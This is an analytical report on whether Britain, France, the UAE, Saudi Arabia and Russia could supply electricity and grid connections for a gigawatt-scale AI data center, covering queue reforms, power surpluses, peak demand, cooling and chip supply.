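Britain reformed the queue for power plants first. By early 2025, more than 700 GW of projects were seeking connections, and some faced waits of over ten years. Weightmans' *Grid Connections And Grid Reform In The UK* (2026) describes how NESO, Ofgem and the government have been replacing "first come, first served" with "first ready and needed". Under the new rule, a power plant has to be both ready to build and needed by the country. Data centers and other large consumers have only had to be ready, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*.

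In July 2026, Ofgem proposed requiring any data center project above 40 MW to put up security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt to hold its place in the connection queue. The developer would get the money back when the site connects and lose it if the project is abandoned. For the reference load of 1.2 GW, the security would be £285 million to £855 million. A company like Microsoft could afford this, but a landowner who only hopes to sell a site probably could not.

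Developers would also have to show at set stages that they have a credible user for the data center, that they are buying the electrical equipment with the longest waits, and that they can finance the work. A project that fails these checks could lose its place in the queue. Ofgem planned to decide on both measures later in 2026 and wants them to cover projects already waiting.

The government also wants to choose which data centers connect first. Under the Data Centre Covenant, which it published with the Budget on October 28, ministers can treat a data center as "strategic" if it meets tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. One test requires a PUE of 1.3 or lower. At a PUE of 1.3, the reference load would draw 1.3 GW.

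Strategic projects would get grid capacity that the government has reserved or that other projects have given up. Ministers may also transfer connection contracts dated before 2030 from one project to another. They have not explained whether the existing holder could refuse or would be compensated, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). The legal powers behind these changes expire in December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026).

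None of this adds lines or substations. In September 2026, the government announced Great British Grid, a publicly owned body that will invest in the network alongside existing companies such as National Grid. The government also promised to let more developers build their own connections. Great British Grid's long-term budget depends on a future spending review, according to Legal 500's *Energy Regulatory Update (UK)* (2026), so it will probably do little for a cluster that has to be running before 2030.

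### What Britain has built, delayed and paused

Britain had no gigawatt-scale AI site in late 2026. Excluding those that companies run for their own use, its data centers have about 2 GW of capacity, most of it built for computing other than AI. Isambard-AI, the public AI supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, uses about 5 MW.

In October 2026, Microsoft pulled out of a data center that the British company Nscale is planning at Loughton, north-east of London. The site was to open in early 2027 with 50 MW for AI, a twentieth of the reference load's IT power. The local network company reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. Microsoft gave no reason and said only that the decision concerned a single site. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue"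 and is looking for other sources of power.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, its project with Nscale and Nvidia in north-east England. OpenAI said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI's complaints about regulation mainly concerned copyright. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports that the company was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing, so British conditions may not have been the only reason for the pause.

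Stargate UK was a small project too. OpenAI had talked of using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. If each needed as much power as one of the newer chips in Memphis, all 31,000 would draw about 80 MW at the meter.

The project's sites were in an AI Growth Zone, one of several areas where the government helps data centers get planning permission and grid connections. In November 2025, the government promised the zones cheaper electricity from April 2027. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and less in northern England. The government is offering it in these regions because data centers there can use wind power that the grid would otherwise waste. At the full Scottish discount, the reference load would save about £250 million a year at full use. OpenAI paused its project several months after this offer.

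The more promising British sites already have heavy industrial connections, or will soon. At the Drax power station in northern England, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the investment company Brookfield plan a data center that would draw up to 100 MW through the station's existing connection by early 2028. Later phases would take power directly from Drax's 2.6 GW of generators, which burn wood pellets. Those generators have enough capacity to supply two reference loads, but the rest of the country uses that electricity now, so other plants would have to replace whatever the data center took. An adviser quoted by EnterpriseAM calls even the first 100 MW ambitious for 2028.

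Teesworks, a former steelmaking site on the north-east coast, could take the whole reference load. National Grid is building a substation there with an initial capacity of 1,440 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is about 1.4 GW for a well-designed load. It should open by the end of 2029, according to ITPro's *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans*. Until then, the site has 200 MVA of spare capacity. A British government that wanted to start before then could split a training run between Teesworks and the first phase at Drax, but together they would provide only about a quarter of the reference load.

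### France's surplus

According to RTE, France exported a record 92.3 TWh more electricity than it imported in 2025, equal to 17% of its production. This surplus averages 10.5 GW, enough energy for almost nine reference loads. RTE puts net exports to Britain alone at 22.6 TWh, enough for two reference loads.

The exports earned €5.4 billion, or about €58 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a year's electricity for the reference load would cost roughly €610 million before network charges and taxes. France would lose very little by selling the power to a domestic data center instead of exporting it.

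The surplus is less secure than the annual total suggests. French consumption is still about 6% below its level before the energy crisis, and a recovery would use up part of the surplus. Many reactors can also go offline at once. In 2022, the state-owned power company EDF had to shut many of them to look for corrosion, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in over 40 years.

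Winter is another weak point because so many French homes use electric heating. On a cold evening, France might have to cut its exports to run a cluster. Britain would then receive less power when its own spare capacity is lowest.

### Reserved sites and announced campuses

A surplus of electricity doesn't help a developer who has to wait years for a grid connection. France has responded by picking sites where the high-voltage network already has room. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the government announced 35 sites suitable for data centers, and EDF offered four of its own, with connections for 2 GW in total. EDF said building on them would save a developer several years.

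The time saved comes mostly from needing less construction. A large data center in an ordinary location may need a new transmission line. Next to an old power station or a 400-kilovolt substation with spare capacity, it may need only a short link and some transformers. The owners of Drax are doing much the same thing, but France has made it a national program. The number of such sites is limited, though, and once data centers have taken them, the next developer will face the usual wait for a connection.

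Investors announced several very large campuses in France in 2025. The computing company Fluidstack signed an agreement with the government for a 1 GW site that was to start operating in 2026. Brookfield promised €20 billion for French AI infrastructure, including a campus of about 1 GW near Cambrai. The largest planned campus, at Fouju, south-east of Paris, is for 1.4 GW and is backed by Nvidia, the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI developer Mistral. They planned to begin construction in the second half of 2026 and start operations in 2028.

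None of these campuses had reached a gigawatt by November 2026. France was also starting from a small base. Data centers connected directly to the transmission network used almost 1 TWh in 2025, and those on the main distribution network used another 3 TWh in 2024. The reference load would use more than twice their combined total. Many American projects have missed their dates, so the Fouju schedule may well slip too.

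### Do price and planning law matter more?

Some people in the industry would say that companies avoid Britain because of expensive electricity and burdensome rules, not the wait for a connection. OpenAI's statement about Stargate UK is good evidence for this view. British industry paid an average of about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2023, according to government statistics, roughly four times the American price and about 45% more than the French one. The largest consumers usually pay less than the average, but the differences between countries are still large.

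Britain's higher electricity prices raise a data center's total cost by a smaller percentage than they raise its energy bill. Dumitriu cites an Epoch AI estimate that energy accounts for 7% of the cost of building and running a 1 GW site in the United States, and says the share rises to about a fifth at British prices. If all other costs are the same, those shares imply that electricity is about 3.3 times as expensive in Britain as in the United States and the whole project costs about 16% more.

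A 16% premium could easily persuade a company to build in Texas or Norway instead. A government that wants a cluster on its own territory can't choose a cheaper country, and it might accept the premium to keep control of the cluster. Cost therefore matters much less for a state program than for attracting private investment, at least in a country as rich as Britain. The AI Growth Zone discount will not change the comparison with the United States much, since even £24 per megawatt-hour is only about an eighth of the gap between the two countries' average prices in 2023.

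Dumitriu also thinks data centers could make electricity cheaper for everyone else, because they would help pay the fixed costs of the grid. He cites an estimate by the energy analyst Robert Boswall that 6 GW of data centers would save other consumers about £2 billion a year, or £69 per household. This is plausible while the grid has spare capacity. But data centers run during the evening peak as well as at night, and 6 GW would use up the current winter margin. If Britain had to build new power plants and lines to serve them, much of the saving could disappear.

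Planning and connection rules explain the delays more convincingly. Britain chose to allocate grid capacity in order of application and to charge almost nothing for a place in the queue, and it can change both policies. If ministers use their new powers firmly, a strategic project could move ahead of dozens of speculative ones. They could also let an "exceptionally strategic" site run temporary generators while it waits, much as xAI did in Memphis.

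But better rules would not remove the construction time. National Grid already has planning permission, land and a customer for the Teesside substation, and it still needs until the end of 2029 to finish it. Priority helps most where the network already has spare capacity. If the local network around Loughton is full, the power companies near London presumably cannot supply the site quickly just by moving it up a list.

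Britain and France could both run the reference load on their existing power plants and pay for it, but they lack a site where they could connect it to the grid soon. For a wealthy state of this size, an old power station or steelworks with a strong grid connection may be more useful than a national surplus of electricity. France's surplus would matter more if it wanted several clusters, because Britain would have to start building power plants much earlier than France would.

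Even at its best site, Britain would probably have to wait until the end of 2029 for the full 1.2 GW. France might have part of the Fouju campus running in 2028. The largest American sites will probably be far bigger by then.

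## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: cheap energy, heat and summer peaks

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, written for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Soliman (2026) calls AI fundamentally "an electricity question" and argues that the Gulf can afford what most of the world cannot. He is right that the Gulf has the fuel, but a cluster also needs power plants that are free to run for it on the hottest nights of the year. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has fewer of those than its gas reserves suggest.

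### The campus and the country

The UAE plans a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE, the part meant for OpenAI, accounts for 1 GW of that, which matches the reference load. Its first phase is 200 MW.

Wood Mackenzie's *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* puts national electricity demand in 2025 at 173 TWh, an average of 19.7 GW. This figure is a projection, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Digital load, clean grid*, so the final total may differ slightly. Dubai has its own utility, which generated 62 TWh that year, according to Khaleej Times' *Dewa reports record 2025 profit as clean energy output surges*. That leaves about 111 TWh for Abu Dhabi and the five smaller emirates. The table assumes a PUE of 1.2 and full use.

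| | IT power (GW) | Facility power (GW) | Energy per year (TWh) | Share of UAE demand | Share of demand outside Dubai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 0.2 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Stargate UAE (reference load) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Whole campus | 5.0 | 6.0 | 52.6 | 30% | 47% |

Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the whole campus would use a quarter of national demand. That would be correct if the 5 GW already included cooling. Idle time would also lower the share. If the campus averaged 60–80% of its capacity, as the sites Epoch AI tracks do, it would use 32 to 42 TWh, or 18–24% of national demand.

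The reference load would take a larger share of average electricity output in the UAE than in Britain (3.6%) or France (1.9%). The Gulf's advantage must therefore come from how quickly it can add power plants.

### Two very different forecasts

Wood Mackenzie estimates that all the UAE's data centers used 3 TWh in 2025 and expects them to use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use 6.3 TWh a year at 60% of capacity. The forecast is therefore consistent with a finished Stargate UAE only if nearly every other data center in the country shuts down.

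The same 6 TWh sometimes appears as a forecast by the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the state company that buys all of Abu Dhabi's power and water. The attribution comes from a press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), which is a weak source because it describes 5.2 TWh as more than 6 TWh. EWEC did not mention data centers when it announced its capacity plan for 2024–2037.

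Abu Dhabi's Department of Energy expects AI to need about 2 GW at first and 5 GW later, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi data centre leaders unite to meet soaring AI demand* (2026). A constant 2 GW load would use 17.5 TWh a year, almost three times Wood Mackenzie's figure for 2030. The emirate's existing data centers have 374 MW of IT capacity.

If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens and the rest slips past 2030, national data center demand could easily end up near 6 TWh, in line with the lower forecast. Grid planners still have to prepare for the higher forecast, because an AI campus adds load in blocks of 100 or 200 MW and a power plant takes years to build. Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a guide for lawyers, that the UAE may need more gas turbines if data centers grow faster than expected.

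### Why August nights are the test

Abu Dhabi's demand swings widely over the year. TRENDS MENA's *Green energy meets 80 percent of Abu Dhabi demand* records a moment when the whole system needed only 7.7 GW. The summer peak was 16.4 GW in 2022, and EWEC expected 24.3 GW by 2030, according to the trade journal MEES. Steady growth between those two figures would put the 2026 peak at about 20 GW. (The National (2026) gives 16 GW as the peak for the entire UAE, which is too low, because the country's average demand is already higher than that.)

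For several months each year, Abu Dhabi has enough idle power plants to run a handful of clusters, but not in August. Air conditioners run day and night that month because the nights stay hot and humid and buildings release heat they stored during the day. Demand probably peaks in the afternoon and drops only a little after dark, while solar output drops to zero, so the other plants have to generate the most power in the evening.

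By a rough estimate, Abu Dhabi might have little capacity to spare on such an evening. It has 25 GW installed, according to an energy official interviewed for The National's *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). He did not say how much of it is solar. The National (2025) reported that the whole UAE had 6.8 GW of renewables at the end of 2024. If half of this, 3.4 GW, belongs to Abu Dhabi, 21.6 GW is left after sunset. If evening demand is 19 GW and 5% of the remaining capacity is under repair, Abu Dhabi has about 1.5 GW to spare, of which the reference load would use 1.2 GW.

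A change of a few percent in any of these assumptions could eliminate the margin or double it. Abu Dhabi could probably run one frontier cluster through the summer on its present plants, with little spare capacity to cover a breakdown, but it could not run the whole campus.

EWEC recommended 5.1 GW of new gas capacity, with 2.6 GW available by 2027 and 2.5 GW by 2028. It expected demand to grow by about 5% a year until 2035. On a 20 GW peak, that is about 1 GW a year, so the reference load equals a little over one year of ordinary growth, and the whole campus equals five or six years. EWEC probably made its plan before G42 and its partners announced the campus in May 2025. If so, other customers already need most of the new capacity.

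The cluster could also help by using less power on summer evenings. Shutting down for five hours every evening from June through August would total 460 hours, slightly more than the 5% of the year that Epoch AI considers workable. Desalination plants with enough storage tanks could also stop for the evening, freeing up some of the power the cluster needs. EWEC expects to have more than 3.5 million cubic metres a day of reverse osmosis capacity by 2031. Reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane, typically needs 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so those plants would draw about 0.5 GW, more than a third of what the reference load needs.

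### Gas, Barakah and solar with batteries

Nuclear power supplies 21% of the UAE's electricity and solar 9%, according to Wood Mackenzie, and nearly all the rest comes from gas. If gas plants supplied the whole campus, they would burn about 10 billion cubic metres a year, compared with 2 billion for the reference load. The UAE has large gas fields, but it also imports gas from Qatar through an undersea pipeline that normally carries roughly 20 billion cubic metres a year. One cluster would hardly affect the country's gas balance, but the whole campus would use about half as much gas as the pipeline carries, and the government would have to produce more, import more or export less.

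EWEC divides its new gas capacity about equally between open-cycle and combined-cycle plants. Open-cycle turbines start quickly and cost less to build, but they waste more fuel. Combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, suit a constant load. Zanon also mentions a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra meant for data centers. At a PUE of 1.2, it could support about 830 MW of IT power if it ran continuously.

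The Barakah nuclear plant has four reactors with a total capacity of more than 5 GW, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They run day and night and could supply four reference loads, but homes and factories already use their output. If the government assigned one reactor to a cluster, gas plants would have to replace that power for everyone else, as other plants would have to replace Drax in Britain. Barakah also makes the summer margin less safe, because a single reactor failing in August would remove about as much power as the reference load uses.

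Solar with batteries is the newest option. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, is building a $6 billion project with EWEC to deliver 1 GW around the clock, starting in 2027. Zanon gives its size as 5.2 GW of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries. A constant 1 GW requires 24 GWh a day. If the panels produce the equivalent of six hours at full output each day, they generate 31 GWh, which leaves a reasonable allowance for losses. Full batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours, easily long enough for a winter night. The grid would still need gas plants ready for several dusty or cloudy days in a row.

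Scaled up to the 1.2 GW of the reference load, the project would cost about $7.2 billion, twice as much as the same capacity in gas turbines at $3,000 per kilowatt. But a gas exporter has a good financial reason to use solar power for its clusters, because the plant saves 2 billion cubic metres of gas a year. At an export price of $10 per million British thermal units, that gas would be worth about $0.7 billion, so the extra investment would pay for itself in about five years, not counting the cost of liquefying the gas for shipment.

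Supplying the whole 5 GW campus would take six such projects, with about 31 GW of panels in total. The UAE's energy minister expects the entire country to have a little over 22 GW of clean capacity by 2031, so most of the campus would have to run on gas if it opened before then.

Data center operators in the UAE also cannot sign the long-term contracts with solar and wind developers that large technology companies use elsewhere, according to Wood Mackenzie. They can install small rooftop systems, buy certificates or generate power on site under a licence. These rules suit a state program, though an American company with climate targets may dislike them. The government owns the only large buyer of electricity in Abu Dhabi and can decide which new plant serves the cluster. It is also preparing a separate tariff for AI data centers, meant to keep their costs off other customers' bills, according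 to MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers*.

### Cooling at 50°C

Estimates of UAE data center efficiency vary considerably. Designers of new desert sites aim for a PUE of 1.18, according to the press release carried by IT Business Net. The telecoms company du reports 1.4 to 1.6 at full load in its existing data centers, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026).

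At a PUE of 1.5, the reference load would draw 1.5 GW and use 13.1 TWh a year, or 7.6% of national demand. Measured figures from du are better evidence than a design target, but its two AI clusters are small, at about 5 MW and 13 MW, and a new site designed around liquid cooling should have a lower PUE. A yearly average of 1.2 is plausible for Stargate UAE, but nobody has shown that a site of that size can achieve it in the Gulf. Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE's cooling system as unknown.

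Cooling will take more power at the summer peak than on average. Operators in Abu Dhabi have to plan for 50°C days, when the air is probably too hot to cool the water without compressors. If the PUE rose from 1.2 to 1.35 in those hours, the site would need another 150 MW when demand on the grid is highest.

Evaporating water would reduce that extra load. The Gulf has almost no fresh water, but a state that can pay for desalination can mostly overcome the shortage. Removing 1.2 GW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 43,000 cubic metres of water a day, or 1.2% of the reverse osmosis capacity that EWEC plans for 2031. Producing that water would use about 7 MW, far less than the 100 MW or so that water-cooled chillers might save. Humidity is a more serious obstacle than water supply, so the best cooling system for the inland desert may be wrong for a coastal site.

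Heat also reduces the output of power plants. A gas turbine takes in a fixed volume of air, and hot air is less dense, so the turbine burns less fuel and produces less power. By a common rule of thumb, it loses 0.5% to 0.9% of its output for every degree above 15°C. At 45°C, it would produce 15–27% less than its rating. To match the 1.2 GW of xAI's 41-turbine plant in Mississippi on a hot afternoon, a plant in Abu Dhabi would need 48 to 56 turbines, not counting spares. Operators can recover some of the loss by cooling the incoming air, which takes water or electricity. A Gulf state copying xAI's method might therefore need to buy about a fifth more equipment than xAI did.

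### Has the first phase started?

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025. That December, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala expected to finish the first phase in the third quarter of 2026 (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that the first American chips had arrived and that the 200 MW would be running "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

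By August, the expected opening date was "this year". In Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), an executive at Khazna, the G42 company building the site, said crews had enclosed both 100 MW buildings within about 12 months of the project's announcement and were installing equipment inside. He said the war with Iran had not delayed deliveries because Khazna had bought hundreds of pieces of equipment early and stored them at the site. In late October, Zanon still described the opening as expected.

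On November 18, Epoch AI still listed the site's current power as 0 MW, but the latest high-resolution satellite image on its page was a year old, which weakens that evidence. The lack of an announcement also suggests that the site was not yet running, since G42, OpenAI and the government all have good reason to announce a working cluster as soon as they have one. The first phase had therefore probably not opened by mid-November. If so, it was at least six weeks behind Mubadala's date, a short delay compared with those at the American sites.

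Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in December 2026. It bases that date partly on a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that is more than a year behind schedule. Its median estimate for the full 1 GW is January 2028, assuming that Khazna builds eight more 100 MW buildings and staggers their construction over several months. The November 2025 image showed no clear sign of those buildings. If work on them started much later than the end of 2025, January 2028 is too early.

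### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia has a much larger power system than the UAE. It generates more than 400 TWh a year, so the reference load would use at most 2.6% of that, a smaller share than in Britain. Peak demand has grown by over 60% since 2010, according to The National, and now exceeds 70 GW. Cooling drives much of this demand, as in the UAE. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand is surging across the Middle East and North Africa* finds that the region's electricity use tripled between 2000 and 2024, mainly because of cooling and desalination.

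Saudi Arabia's AI program runs through Humain, a company that the country's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Humain aims for about 1.9 GW of data center capacity by 2030. If that figure refers to IT power, the sites would draw 2.3 GW at a PUE of 1.2 and use 20 TWh a year, around 5% of present Saudi generation. In 2025 the company planned to open its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, during 2026 with up to 100 MW each. Together they would have up to a fifth of the reference load's IT power.

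The firm orders are also small compared with the target. Humain's agreement with Nvidia covers up to 500 MW over five years, according to UA.News, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a cabinet of 72 chips draws about 140 kW, so the first batch needs roughly 35 MW. To reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, Humain would have to add an average of more than 450 MW a year from late 2026, which is close to the maximum covered by the entire five-year Nvidia agreement. It will probably miss the target by a wide margin unless it signs much larger contracts soon.

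Power is unlikely to be the reason. Saudi Arabia generates most of its electricity from gas and much of the rest from oil. An oil-fired plant that converts a little under 40% of its fuel's heat into electricity would burn about 45,000 barrels a day to supply the reference load, or around half a percent of the kingdom's usual oil production. Running a data center this way would be expensive and dirty, but a lack of fuel cannot stop the project.

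The Saudi government would prefer to use gas and solar, along with batteries that it is now buying. Hundt and colleagues describe a tender in November 2024 for four battery sites and another in April 2026 for six more, each with 500 MW of power and 2,000 MWh of storage. Each site can run at full power for four hours, which covers the evening peak, and gas and oil plants supply the rest of the night. Supplying the reference load from batteries through a 13-hour night would take nearly 16 GWh, a third of the roughly 48 GWh of storage that Saudi Arabia aims to have by 2030. In the same guide, published by Chambers, Hundt and colleagues expect large data centers in the Gulf to use on-site gas turbines and batteries alongside the public grid.

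### What energy cannot buy

Soliman argues that Iran's wartime attacks on the Gulf, which damaged American-owned data centers, did not weaken the region's real strengths. He lists these as sovereign funds that invest for decades, cheap and abundant energy, and a location close to users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar still plan a combined 8 to 10 GW of AI capacity. Events since he wrote in May have partly supported him. Khazna kept building, and the Abu Dhabi energy official reported in August that the war had damaged none of the emirate's power or water plants.

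Each of the three strengths is smaller than Soliman claims. He says no other class of investor pays $30 to $50 billion for a single gigawatt, but Amazon has already built about that much at New Carlisle. Even if energy cost $50 per megawatt-hour instead of $100, the reference load would save only about $0.5 billion a year, on a project that costs $38 billion to build. Location hardly matters for training a model, but it does matter for serving users, since a signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast.

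The best evidence against Soliman is that UAE officials are revising the campus plan because of the attacks, according to six people interviewed for Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four of the six expect a network of data centers spread across the country instead of a single campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Soliman concedes that some American technology companies have taken a wait-and-see attitude, and that strikes on Gulf power plants would change his view of the energy advantage. There is still a case for a Gulf cluster, but the war has added costs and risks that a site in Texas doesn't have.

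Soliman's list doesn't include chips, which neither state can make. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that Khazna was already building in October 2025, while the American rules for exporting the chips were still undefined. To get access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

Stargate UAE could well have power for its next buildings before it has the chips to fill them. One year of the reported allowance for G42 and Oracle, about 100,000 chips, would fill only the first 200 MW. At the same power per chip, filling 1 GW would take five years of deliveries. Newer chips draw more power each, so fewer would be needed, but January 2028 still looks too early to fill the full 1 GW unless Washington raises the allowance or American companies bring in chips under their own licences.

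Owning the site would not give the UAE full use of it. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, but OpenAI is the user. To train its own frontier model there, the government would need to reserve part of the cluster in its contracts or take computers away from OpenAI, its most important partner. Taking them away would put future chip licences at risk.

The Gulf also imports most of the workers and equipment that a fast project needs. Mehdi Paryavi, head of the International Data Center Authority, an industry body, says the region still lacks a skilled workforce. China's BYD supplied the batteries for Bisha, one of the largest Saudi storage sites. Both states can afford these imports and have usually been able to obtain them, so depending on them slows the two states less than it would slow a country under sanctions.

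If the United States stopped issuing export licences, the UAE could try to fill its data centers with Huawei's chips. The less efficient variant of the reference load would draw 3.2 GW and use about 28 TWh a year, or 16% of national demand. Abu Dhabi could perhaps build enough gas plants for that by the early 2030s. But it would also need to buy chips equivalent to about 1.27 million H100s from Huawei, which cannot make enough to replace Nvidia's chips in China.

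## Russia: large reserves of energy in the wrong places

Power plants on Russia's main grid generated 1,166 TWh in 2025, according to the state news agency TASS, more than twice as much as France produced. The reference load would use 0.9% of the Russian total, and the site would need 2 billion cubic metres of gas a year, about 0.3% of Russian production. Yet in early 2026, network companies in Moscow began refusing to connect new data centers because they had no capacity left.

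Russia as a whole has spare generating capacity on paper. Demand reached a record 177.5 GW on January 26, 2026, according to *Энергосистемы России* (2026) by Fyodor Opadchiy, who heads the System Operator, the company that runs the Russian grid. He lists 255 GW of power plants, while TASS, citing the same company, gives 271 GW. Even the lower figure is 78 GW above that peak. Much of this surplus is not available in practice, and some plants have no transmission line to the people who need the power.

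Russia's electricity shortages are local. National consumption fell by 1.1% in 2025, when the System Operator had forecast a 3% rise, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's falling power demand highlights growing stagnation*. The difference between forecast and actual consumption is about 48 TWh, enough for four reference loads. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claimed in October 2025 that Russia was 25 GW short of electricity, as Muravskyi (2025) reports in *Russia unable to cope with growing electricity shortages*, but this is hard to believe. A shortage of that size would have forced the operator to cut off about a seventh of peak demand, and the grid met the highest demand in its history less than four months after the claim.

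### Where the spare power is

The System Operator divides the main grid into seven regions. For each region, the table shows Opadchiy's figures for the power that data centers and crypto mines may draw and the additional power for which new projects have approved connection terms. The last column is based on his comments in PRIME's *В "Системном операторе" рассказали о запасах мощностей для дата-центров* (2026), comments by the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, in Antipov's *Российская цифровизация упёрлась в розетку. Дата-центрам не хватает электричества* (2026), and the government's building plans.

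| Grid region | Existing data centers and mines (MW) | Planned (MW) | Spare power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberia | 2,139 | 1,579 | Officials disagree |
| Center | 1,284 | 1,722 | Almost none in Moscow, some elsewhere |
| Middle Volga | 396 | 204 | Some |
| Northwest | 228 | 423 | Some |
| Urals | 196 | 246 | Some |
| South | 75 | 15 | Short, especially in Dagestan |
| East | 7 | 0 | Little without new plants |

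The Northwest, around St. Petersburg, is probably the best place for a first cluster. Opadchiy says new customers can connect there without more power plants. He did not say how many customers, and the reference load would be a large one, equal to 7.6% of the region's record demand.

Siberia has a reputation for surplus power because of its big Soviet dams on the Angara and Yenisei rivers. ServerNews' *Минэнерго России предложило строить ИИ ЦОД в Сибири* (2026) reports that the Energy Ministry recommended the region for AI data centers in September 2026, arguing that it has enough energy and that AI sites do not need to respond quickly. The System Operator is much less optimistic. Opadchiy has forecast Siberia's electricity balance for 2031, assuming the government does not build the plants in its plan for 2042. The last row of this table subtracts the reference load from his figures.

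| Data centers and mines in Siberia in 2031 | Average year (TWh) | Dry year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and planned | −5.4 | −15.2 |
| Existing only | −1.0 | −10.9 |
| None | +6.4 | −3.4 |
| Only the reference load, at full use | −4.1 | −13.9 |

Even if the government closed every other data center and crypto mine in Siberia, one frontier cluster at full use would leave the region short of electricity in an average year. At 60% of full use, the cluster would consume almost exactly the surplus. The next few winters look easier because the reservoirs held 26% more water than normal in September 2026, but a state can't count on wet years when it plans a cluster.

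New plants would solve this, and the 2042 plan includes 16.8 GW for Siberia. But the region added only 8 GW in the past 30 years, according to Aleksei Khlebov, who runs the Siberian grid for the System Operator (RusCable, *Алексей Хлебов обозначил ключевые вызовы энергосистемы Сибири на форуме «Эффективная энергетика»*, 2026). To meet the plan, construction would have to go about four times as fast. Almost a third of the planned capacity is solar, which would generate very little on a January evening.

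Transmission within Siberia is also limited. The southeast, beyond Lake Baikal, is the weakest part of the region's power system, and the System Operator wants a 1,420 km direct-current line to bring it electricity from the Krasnoyarsk area. Another 2.4 GW of power plants should open in the southeast within six years. Access to Siberia's spare hydropower therefore depends on where in the region a data center is built.

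On November 24, 2026, President Vladimir Putin ordered the government to approve a program of data centers in coal-mining regions by the end of the year, with special attention to Kuzbass and Yakutia. Kuzbass makes some sense as a site because it is one of only two parts of the Siberian grid where electricity use did not grow between 2021 and 2025, so its coal plants may have spare capacity. Yakutia is a much weaker choice because the reference load would equal three-quarters of the region's record demand of 1.6 GW.

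### The wait in Moscow

About 80% of Russian data centers are in Moscow, according to Shadaev. Opadchiy's figures look so different because they include crypto mines, many of which are in Siberia, where power is cheap.

Electricity demand in Moscow and the surrounding region reached a record 21.1 GW in February 2026. Large companies have reserved the remaining capacity for 2026 to 2028, according to CNews' *В Москве кончилось электричество для новых ЦОДов. Остатки забронированы крупными игроками* (2026). New power plants are due between 2027 and 2030 and new high-voltage lines between 2030 and 2032. The main relief projects are a 480 MW unit at the Kashira power station, due in 2030, and a line from the Novovoronezh nuclear plant, as reported in RB.RU's *Москва столкнулась с дефицитом электричества для новых ЦОДов*. The Kashira unit could supply 40% of the reference load.

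Developers have applied to connect 2.23 GW of data centers in the Moscow region, but the forecast behind the 2026–2031 grid plan did not include 1.7 GW of that, according to ServerNews' *Со своим можно*. A deputy minister said in May 2026 that officials were studying how to let construction resume within five to seven years at most. A developer who applies now may therefore wait until 2031 or 2033, which is no shorter than the wait in Loughton, near London.

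Companies could build elsewhere, but most of their customers are in Moscow. An executive at Cloud.ru, a large Russian cloud company, says a distant site would increase delays for those users. Such delays matter for a bank's data center but hardly for training a model, so a state program would be much freer to build in the Northwest or the Volga region than the companies now queueing in Moscow.

The engineering company High Energy surveyed 1,200 people in the data-center industry, and 64% reported running into a power shortage during the past year, according to Kommersant's *Почти две трети участников рынка ЦОД в России столкнулись с нехваткой мощностей* (2026). About 34% had postponed a data center, 16% had built a smaller one, 8% had suspended construction and 3% had given up on a project. High Energy recommends on-site gas engines, so it has some interest in finding a shortage. The survey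 also counted individuals, so several respondents may have described the same project.

Construction has slowed. Operators opened about 5,000 commercial rack spaces in 2025, down from 11,000 in 2024. Analysts at CNews attribute part of this drop to RTK-TsOD, the state-controlled market leader, which had opened more than 10,000 spaces in two years and needed time to fill them. *Capacity Shortage* (www1.ru, 2025) reports that high borrowing costs also hold projects back. The Bank of Russia raised its main interest rate to 21% in October 2024, and rates near that level make an empty server hall very expensive to own.

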